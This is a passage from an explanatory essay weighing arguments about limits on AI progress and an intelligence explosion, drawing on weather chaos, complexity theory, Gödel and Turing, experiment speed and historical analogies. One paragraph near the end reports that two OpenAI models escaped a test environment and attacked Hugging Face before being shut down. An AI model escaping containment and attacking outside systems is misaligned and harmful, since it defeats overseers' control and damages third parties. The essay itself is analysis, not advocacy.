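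Weather forecasters would have to make the errors in their starting measurements about 10¹⁰⁷ times smaller to forecast a year ahead instead of ten days. No instrument could measure that precisely. The temperature of a cubic metre of air is an average over about 10²⁵ moving molecules, so it has no definite value beyond about twelve digits.

The atmosphere is probably even less predictable than this formula suggests, because small errors grow faster than large ones. An error about one cloud quickly becomes an error about a storm, which more slowly becomes an error about the weather over a continent. Suppose that removing the largest errors extends a forecast by five days, removing the next largest adds two and a half, and each further step adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then never exceeds ten days, however small the remaining errors become. This finite limit is the butterfly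 effect in its strict sense. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that starting errors ten times smaller than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

Vonich and Hakim's results challenge that limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecasts with the actual weather, then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. They also adjusted the starting conditions of 61 forecasts to fit the following 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

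Vonich and Hakim conclude that a forecast can stay good for about a month if it begins from the right starting conditions. But they needed the later weather to find those conditions, and the forecasts stopped being useful before the end of the 32 days of known weather. The adjusted conditions also worked less well in Pangu-Weather, a model built by Huawei. At four days they cut its error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so some of the adjustment was probably just cancelling GraphCast's mistakes.

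GraphCast may also be easier to predict than the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast details. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The hourly version captures more of the fast changes, and tiny errors grow much more quickly in it, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. It also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up.

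Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than models trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. AI forecasting models seem to do well partly because they learn the average effect of small details without tracking them.

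Vonich and Hakim suggest another explanation for the missing butterfly effect, that small errors may hardly affect large-scale weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models and found that errors did spread to larger scales, but that the models struggled to capture the rapid growth of very small ones. That fits the view that the models are missing something real. But the dispute is over whether the forecast horizon is nearer two weeks or four, and neither would let a superintelligence predict the weather on a particular day next year.

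This research also gives a reason to be wary of arguments from limits. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate applies to a forecaster who needs a past day that closely matches today. AI models learn general patterns instead, so models trained on about 40 years of data can now beat the best physics-based models on many measures.

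Gwern also repeats a saying attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. A cyclist can't predict a bicycle's wobbles a minute ahead but can correct each one as it happens. Similarly, a machine that could observe a market or a battle every hour and respond would need good forecasts for only about an hour. Chaos is therefore a much less serious obstacle to continuous control than to plans that can't be revised.

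### What 32 orders of magnitude can't search

Some problems are hard because the number of possibilities grows quickly. An encryption key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Forethought's upper estimate for AI progress is 32 orders of magnitude more effective compute, a factor of about 2¹⁰⁶. With that increase, a computer that could try every 80-bit key today could try every 186-bit key, but it still couldn't try every 256-bit key, a length already in common use.

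| How the work grows with the size of the problem, n | What 10³² times as much computation buys |
|---|---|
| n | A problem 10³² times as large |
| n² | A problem 10¹⁶ times as large |
| n³ | A problem 46 billion times as large |
| 2ⁿ | A problem with 106 more bits |

A quantum computer could search for a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, which would raise the gain from 106 bits to about 213. A longer key would easily cancel that advantage too.

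But an intelligence that can't guess a key may still be able to read the message, because the mathematics of encryption doesn't protect the computer that stores the key. Gwern describes how the American National Security Agency got around encryption, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked. It planted hardware in computers while they were in the post, tapped the cables between data centres and stole keys. Genewein and colleagues mention that an AI system has already found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

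### Does complexity keep AI weak?

Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against a runaway explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the machine's own level.

Gwern replies that the machine could copy itself, producing a successor at 100% of its level. Naam's calculation also assumes that each design starts from scratch with a fixed amount of work. If research accumulates, difficulty that rises with the square implies returns to research of r = 1/2. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows but doesn't reverse.

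Gwern reconstructs the broader argument roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to do belong to very hard classes of problem.
2. Nobody can solve such problems unless they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
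6. Therefore AI will make little difference.

Gwern considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. The first step relies on worst cases. For example, nobody knows a fast method that finds the shortest route through every set of cities. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 cities, where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

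That example also supports the opposing argument. If ordinary software already finds a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible, a superintelligence can shorten that route by at most 0.05%. Approximate answers make hard problems manageable for people as well as machines, so they sometimes leave very little for greater intelligence to add.

Gwern replies to the fourth and fifth steps that a small edge can decide a contest. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, compared with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. That gives Komodo an expected score of about 94% per game. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. A smaller edge makes the argument more convincing, since 94% is already large. A player with a 55% chance in each game would win a match of 1,001 games more than 99.9% of the time. But in a single game, that player's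 chance is little better than a coin toss, so the argument works best for traders and companies that compete thousands of times.

A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and claims, too strongly, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, on the grounds that its results mainly concern fully general, deterministic methods. Complexity theory is a good guide to what AI can't do when somebody has deliberately made the problem hard. Encryption, for example, works because its designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, not just the worst one, and because an approximately correct key is useless.

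Most of these limits are also unproven. The exponential time hypothesis says that, for certain problems, the work must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it that AI systems produced in 2026. If one of them holds up, such problems might become much easier, though still hard. For example, if the work grew as 2^√n, a computer that could handle 6,400 variables could handle about 34,600 after 32 orders of magnitude of progress. If it grew as 2ⁿ, the same progress would add only 106 variables.

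### What Gödel and Turing ruled out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had written such a program, H. Then a programmer could write another program, D, that

1. takes the text of any program,
2. uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text, and
3. does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever".

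If D is given its own text, it runs forever when H's answer is that it stops, and stops when H's answer is that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. It applies to any set of axioms that a computer could list and that is enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the axioms don't contradict each other, some true statements about whole numbers don't follow from them. Adding one of those statements as an axiom leaves others unprovable. The axioms also can't be used to prove their own consistency.

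These results rule out a machine that answers every mathematical question and a checker that finds every fault in every program. They still allow a machine that proves far more theorems than people can, or one that finds every fault in the programs we use. The limits apply to people too. A mathematician who works from a fixed set of axioms leaves the same questions unanswered as a computer using them.

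Gödel's theorem limits what a self-improving machine can prove about its successor. The machine can't use its own axioms to prove that a successor with the same axioms will never prove anything false, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. But it could still test the successor and prove narrower facts about it, as engineers do with aircraft software.

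The halting problem applies in full only to computers with unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. In principle, watching any program on a real computer for long enough would therefore show whether it stops. But with just 50 bytes of memory, that could take 10¹²⁰ steps, which is Lloyd's upper estimate for everything the universe has computed so far. For real machines, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation needed rather than logic, and faster methods may work for particular programs.

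### Experiments take their own time

Knowledge that nobody can deduce has to come from observation, and some observations are slow. If ten six-month studies of mice must happen one after another, they take five years. A machine that thinks a million times faster can't shorten any of them. A better scientist might need only three studies, which would take 18 months, or might find a faster experiment.

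Engineers already speed up tests of how materials decay by heating them. Many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10 °C of extra heat, so a test at 50 °C above normal can compress ten years of decay into less than four months. The result is misleading if the material decays differently at the higher temperature, so someone has to check that with a slower test. Economies are even harder to test, because a government can't run the same year twice with two different interest rates, and no simulation is accurate enough to replace the experiment.

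In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tries to estimate how much such delays matter in biology. He imagines millions of AI systems that are each cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner and think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

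By Amdahl's law, even a tenfold speed-up in research is hard to achieve. If waiting for experiments takes up half of a project's time, researchers who think instantly must still cut the waiting to a fifth of its original length by choosing better experiments or running more of them at once. Amodei thinks many discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

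Some delays, such as clinical trials, depend partly on the quality of the idea being tested. Amodei observes that many trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need thousands of patients to see any benefit. If a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. But a one-year trial still can't show that a drug prevents a disease over 20 years.

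### Marginal returns to intelligence

More generally, Amodei asks how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists ask the same about labour and machinery. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things besides intelligence that can limit progress: the speed of the outside world, data, predictability, what people and laws allow, and what physics allows.

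These shortages can ease over time. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. A cleverer physicist might not help this year, but could design a cheaper accelerator that produces the data ten years from now. Amodei therefore expects intelligence to overcome many of the obstacles, but not the laws of physics.

He argues that returns in biology are high because a few researchers make many of the most important discoveries, and because some discoveries came decades later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Successful researchers also attract money and talented students, which helps them succeed again. CRISPR looks obvious only in hindsight, since a scientist in 1990 would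 have had to pick it out from thousands of other curiosities.

Later evidence fits his idea fairly well. AI weather models match or beat physics-based ones with a tiny fraction of the computation, yet even the best still lose their skill after a week or two. Most of the AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list are in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the work without a slow laboratory experiment. One system translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. The main biological example is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, and laboratories still have to test its proposals. But companies also train AI mostly on tasks that computers can check, so the pattern may partly reflect their choices rather than the returns to intelligence in each field.

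We also can't infer much from Amodei's estimate about machines far more intelligent than Nobel Prize winners. Such a machine might learn from one experiment what a Nobel Prize winner would learn from ten. Or even the best possible analysis of the first experiment might leave several explanations open, and the machine would have to run a second.

Ho complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular inventions are. He notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. The right idea was not enough, because somebody still had to build the engines, pumps and guidance systems.

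The same approach works for Cotra's spacecraft. At 90% of the speed of light, a 1,000-tonne ship would have kinetic energy equal to about 180 years of the world's current energy use, whatever its design, so its builders would first need a vast power supply. Ho cites a design by Damon Binder for a solar industry that could double in weeks if robot labour were already abundant. Starting from one gigawatt and doubling every three weeks, such an industry would take about 15 months to become large enough to supply the ship's kinetic energy within a year. A forecast of one or two years would therefore leave almost no time to build the first robots or test the ship.

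## What do the analogies show?

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks defends his view that human-level AI is much further off than most experts think. He admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. Anyone can do the same, because history has a precedent for almost every forecast. To test a comparison, it helps to ask whether the two cases work by the same mechanism, which quantity in one corresponds to which in the other, and whether any difference between them would break the inference.

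### The nuclear chain reaction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering a small pile of uranium, where it causes a brief disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance could grow until it destroyed the pile. Turing asked whether minds or machines could behave the same way.

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies the comparison to self-improving AI. Its example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape, and others split more atoms. If each fission causes k new fissions on average, then after n generations the reaction is kⁿ times as strong as at the start. The table begins with a million fissions.

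| Generations | k = 0.99 | k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 366,000 | 2.7 million |
| 500 | 6,600 | 145 million |
| 1,000 | 43 | 21 billion |

A 2% difference in k becomes a 500-million-fold difference in the result. But a pile with k below one still amplifies. At k = 0.99, each fission started from outside leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), or 100, fissions before the chain dies out. With a steady supply of neutrons, the radiation therefore rises and then levels off. Fermi saw this several times as he pulled out a control rod in small steps. He then correctly predicted that pulling it out another twelve inches would make the radiation climb without levelling off. With k at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes. It had risen about 16,000-fold when Fermi stopped the reaction after 28 minutes, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online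 companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

AI research could have the same kind of threshold, which it would cross when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of equal value. Formally, returns to research, r, must exceed one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI has crossed the threshold. More computers or researchers can speed up progress without changing how strongly each improvement feeds the next, just as a stronger neutron source raises the radiation in a pile without changing k. The doubling that Anthropic may have seen in 2026 could therefore be a rise that levels off, as radiation does in a pile below the threshold.

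The comparison fails because k is nearly constant in a uranium pile but may change as software improves. One fission is much like another, but as Yudkowsky acknowledges, a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Suppose k starts at 1.01 and falls by 0.0001 per generation because improvements get harder to find. The reaction then grows by about 65% over 100 generations before fading. If improvements get easier to find, k rises and growth is faster than it would be with a constant k. The analogy gives no reason to expect improvements to get easier rather than harder to find.

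Many people also confuse this analogy with the sudden jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the chain reaction in a single pile hardly explains this jump. Older explosives also used chain reactions, but chemical ones, and no energy source falls between chemical and nuclear reactions. AI has no obvious equivalent of that gap, so the sudden arrival of atomic bombs is poor evidence that AI will arrive suddenly.

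### Falcons, aircraft and light

The companion site also has a character who thinks a pile of uranium is safe because every such process must hit a limit. Another character answers that a bullet also has a maximum speed but still goes through skin. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how high the limit on intelligence is.

*Human level is not the limit*, a LessWrong post, argues that the limit on intelligence is high because evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't have. For example, a human head has to fit through the birth canal, while a computer can be the size of a warehouse. This reasoning is easier to check for speed than for intelligence, because speed has an agreed unit.

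| | Top speed (km/h) | Multiple of the falcon's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Peregrine falcon, diving | 390 | 1 |
| SR-71 Blackbird, a jet aircraft | 3,500 | 9 |
| Apollo 10, returning from the moon | 39,900 | 100 |
| Parker Solar Probe, passing the sun | 690,000 | 1,800 |
| Light | 1.08 billion | 2.8 million |

A falcon has to grow from an egg and find its own food, and each of its ancestors had to be able to survive too. Engineers designing aircraft could start afresh with metal and kerosene. Brains seem to have evolved under similar constraints that engineers could avoid, and they didn't evolve for science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that humans are "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because the first species clever enough to start one did so before any cleverer species could.

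But evolution doesn't always stop far from the limit. A rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light, so no camera can detect less. Some tasks also have a best possible result. As a reader commented on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, a spreadsheet adds much faster than a person, but it can't improve on a correct sum. We therefore need separate evidence that evolution stopped far from the limit on intelligence, as it did with flight speed, rather than near it, as it did with detecting dim light.

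One candidate is the speed of the parts. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor steps in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. Another Astral Codex Ten reader objected that a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons working at once, while a large supercomputer has perhaps a million processors, so each processor would have to do the work of 100,000 neurons in turn. These can both be right, because the first calculation is about how fast a thought could run with unlimited hardware, and the second is about how fast it would run on a particular machine.

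Genewein and colleagues argue for a high ceiling without using animal analogies. They list advantages that AI could have over people, including larger working memory and faster sharing of what it has learned, and infer that AI collectives are unlikely to level off near the human level. They think the limit may instead depend on how far effective compute can grow. Their argument is better evidence than the falcon analogy because it concerns properties of minds and computers.

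### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, gives a less encouraging example, the speed of airliners. They flew at 170 km/h in the 1920s and nearly 1,000 km/h in the 1950s. Six more decades at that rate of growth would have taken them to about 35,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit. Instead they slowed down slightly. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the aeronautics professor Mark Drela says airliners now cruise at 480 to 510 knots, compared with 525 for the Boeing 707, mainly to save fuel.

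Air speeds up as it flows over a wing, so parts of the flow become supersonic before the aircraft does, and drag rises sharply. Boeing designed an airliner to fly at 98% of the speed of sound. According to The NESS, the company dropped it in 2002 in favour of the Dreamliner, which cruises at 85%. Concorde had already flown at twice the speed of sound. According to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, the nine Concordes still flying in 2003 were said to be at least breaking even, but air travel was in a slump, high maintenance costs lay ahead, and the manufacturer stopped supporting them.

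AI progress could stop in the same way, at a level where further improvement costs more than customers will pay. Ord distinguishes several ceilings on an intelligence explosion, most of them below the limits set by physics. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best use of that chip. He also thinks progress could stall before either limit because of flaws in the AI that started the explosion. Anyone who forecasts that an explosion will continue to the limits of intelligence itself therefore has to explain why none of these ceilings would stop it first.

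Each increase in an airliner's speed costs more and is worth less than the last. Doubling the speed of a six-hour flight saves three hours, the next doubling saves an hour and a half, and all further doublings together can't save more than the hour and a half that remains. Extra intelligence similarly has limited value for filling in a tax return, but probably not for finding drugs or competing with a rival's AI. An airliner also can't help design its successor, so a faster one doesn't make the next one cheaper to develop.

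Cegłowski was writing about computers and the internet. He thought the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people's devices were already good enough. That was reasonable for phones, but AI companies soon wanted all the performance they could get. His forecast shows how the comparison can fail, since a level that is good enough for one use may be far too low for another that nobody has thought of yet.

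Cruising speed is also only one measure of aviation. Airlines carried about 100 million passengers in 1960 and 4.5 billion in 2019. By analogy, AI could stop getting cleverer and still transform the economy, because companies could run far more of it for less money.

### A city and a country's GDP

Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city, not a single meta-mind". A city grows as people arrive, specialise and depend on one another, and nobody designs or understands the whole. The analogy supports their case for building institutions instead of trying to prevent one all-powerful machine.

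The mechanism fits much of human history well. It fits AI less well, because a company can run a million copies of one model and give them all the same goal. From outside, that looks more like an army than a city, where people have their own interests and can disobey or leave.

Cities also don't necessarily grow gradually. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) found that new patents in American cities scaled with population to the power of 1.27, so a city with twice as many people had about 2.4 times as many new patents. This may be partly because inventive people move to large cities. But if a city's output also determines how fast it grows, any exponent above one gives hyperbolic growth. So even if intelligence is organised like a city, it could still grow quickly.

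Vinding prefers the comparison with GDP, which also has countless causes and which nobody expects to explode. He thinks world GDP measures how well a randomly chosen person can achieve a wide range of goals far better than IQ does.

In each analogy, many parts have to improve together, and the slowest holds back the rest. That constraint is real, but a quantity with many causes can still jump when one of them changes enough. Guyana's GDP, for example, grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of new offshore oil fields. This shows only that having many causes doesn't guarantee slow growth. Guyana isn't a model for the world economy, which can't import an oil industry from elsewhere.

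GDP could also fail to show an intelligence explosion that was happening. It measures output at market prices, so if the price of a calculation falls a thousandfold while people do a thousand times as many, spending on calculations stays the same. Vinding accepts that GDP leaves out a lot of information, but that information may be what matters for a question about intelligence.

### The event horizon

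Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." As Klainerman recounts, Elon Musk had put humanity "on the event horizon" four months earlier, and in 1983 Vinge had compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole.

An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can return. Someone falling into a very large black hole would feel nothing unusual at the boundary, which fits Altman's remark in his essay about how normal life still seems. But nobody can locate an event horizon exactly from conditions nearby, because its position depends on whether light will escape at any time in the future. Saying that AI has passed one implies that nobody will ever be able to turn back.

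Altman's evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. He says the hardest scientific insights are behind us, scientists report being two or three times as productive, and revenue from AI is paying for more data centres. These are reasons to expect further progress, but people could still decide to stop. He describes AI's help with AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He also calls progress "one smooth curve", and an exponential curve has no special point where a horizon could be.

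On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) reject this claim in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who says that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. If so, AI has not passed a point of no return, which is what distinguishes an event horizon from other milestones.

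Klainerman doubts that the threshold has been crossed. Chemists have made many of the components of a living cell, he notes, but they can't get the components to sustain one another, and reactions that work alone can fail when combined. He thinks AI that improves parts of itself under human direction is similarly far from a process that sustains itself. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that separate successes will combine into a working whole. But an AI company, unlike a cell, can keep running with parts missing, because people can do whatever the machines can't and hand over one task at a time.

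### Could a machine ever be larger than a person?

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day parody, argues that no machine will ever be larger than a human. It accepts that lamp posts exceed people in narrow dimensions but treats general largeness as a different matter. Each of its seven arguments resembles one that people make about intelligence.

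| Argument about size | Similar argument about intelligence | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands how bodies grow | Nobody understands the brain | Ignorance may delay progress |
| Height, weight and volume are different measures | Intelligence has many dimensions | Overall comparisons need weights when each side wins on some measures |
| People can stand on chairs or on each other | People can understand anything, given time and tools | The claim about eventual understanding |
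| Fear of large things evolved | Belief in superintelligence is like a religion | Nothing, as a reason to think the belief false |
| A machine plus a person is larger than the machine | People with AI will always outdo AI alone | It may be true of some tasks |
| A machine can't "live large" | A machine can't be conscious | A separate question about consciousness |
| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem forbid it | The same two theories put minds beyond computers | The real limits on what anyone can prove |

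The parody works because we know that cranes exist. If an argument leads from true premises to the conclusion that they can't, its form is unreliable, and it is just as unreliable when the subject is intelligence. This most weakens claims of impossibility based on ignorance, on the lack of a single scale or on the motives of believers. For example, Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions would apply equally to size, yet a lorry is larger than a person in height, weight and volume.

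Deutsch's argument holds up better because it starts from Turing's theorem that a universal machine exists, and no similar theorem supports the analogy of standing on a chair. The argument about teams is weaker for intelligence than for size, because adding a person to a machine always makes the combination larger, but a weak player who overrules a chess program makes it play worse.

None of the parody's seven arguments is about cost, diminishing returns or dates, so the parody does not apply to Dettmers's case. Garfinkel and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose to prove impossibility because many people who worry about supersized machines already accept that they are unlikely soon. Those people think distant or improbable dangers are worth preparing for, just as people wear seatbelts in case of a crash.

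The same method also works against optimists. The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* describes a chart of the fastest human vehicles, presented by George Whitesides of Virgin Galactic. If speeds resumed their old tenfold increases, the line would reach the speed of light by 2060 and pass it soon afterwards. A steep trend and the poor performance of animals therefore aren't enough to show that machines can keep improving, because the same evidence would show that spacecraft can travel faster than light.

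### Possibility, rates and levels

One real case is enough to show that something is possible. Fermi's pile shows that a feedback process can level off at 56 layers of material and run away at 57. The Parker Solar Probe shows that machines can far outperform anything that evolved, and airliners show that a technology can stop well short of what physics allows. These possibilities don't conflict, so AI could improve explosively, surpass people by a wide margin and then settle far below any physical limit.

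We can't infer the rate of growth from an analogy, because the rate depends on details the two cases don't share. At k = 1.0006, a reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double. Each generation in Fermi's pile took about a tenth of a second, so the reaction doubled in two minutes. If each generation were a three-month training run, doubling at the same k would take 290 years. A slightly higher k could also have shortened the generations in the pile. Some neutrons emerge only after a delay, and if k had been about 0.0065 higher, the reaction could have grown without them, too fast for anyone to control.

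An analogy also can't show how high a limit on intelligence would be. The speed of light is about 2.8 million times that of a diving falcon and 1.2 million times that of an airliner, but neither ratio can be converted into a number of discoveries or a test score. Fermi knew when his pile would become critical because he had measured its radiation as his team added each layer. The nearest equivalent for AI is r, and nobody has yet measured it precisely enough to tell whether it is above one.
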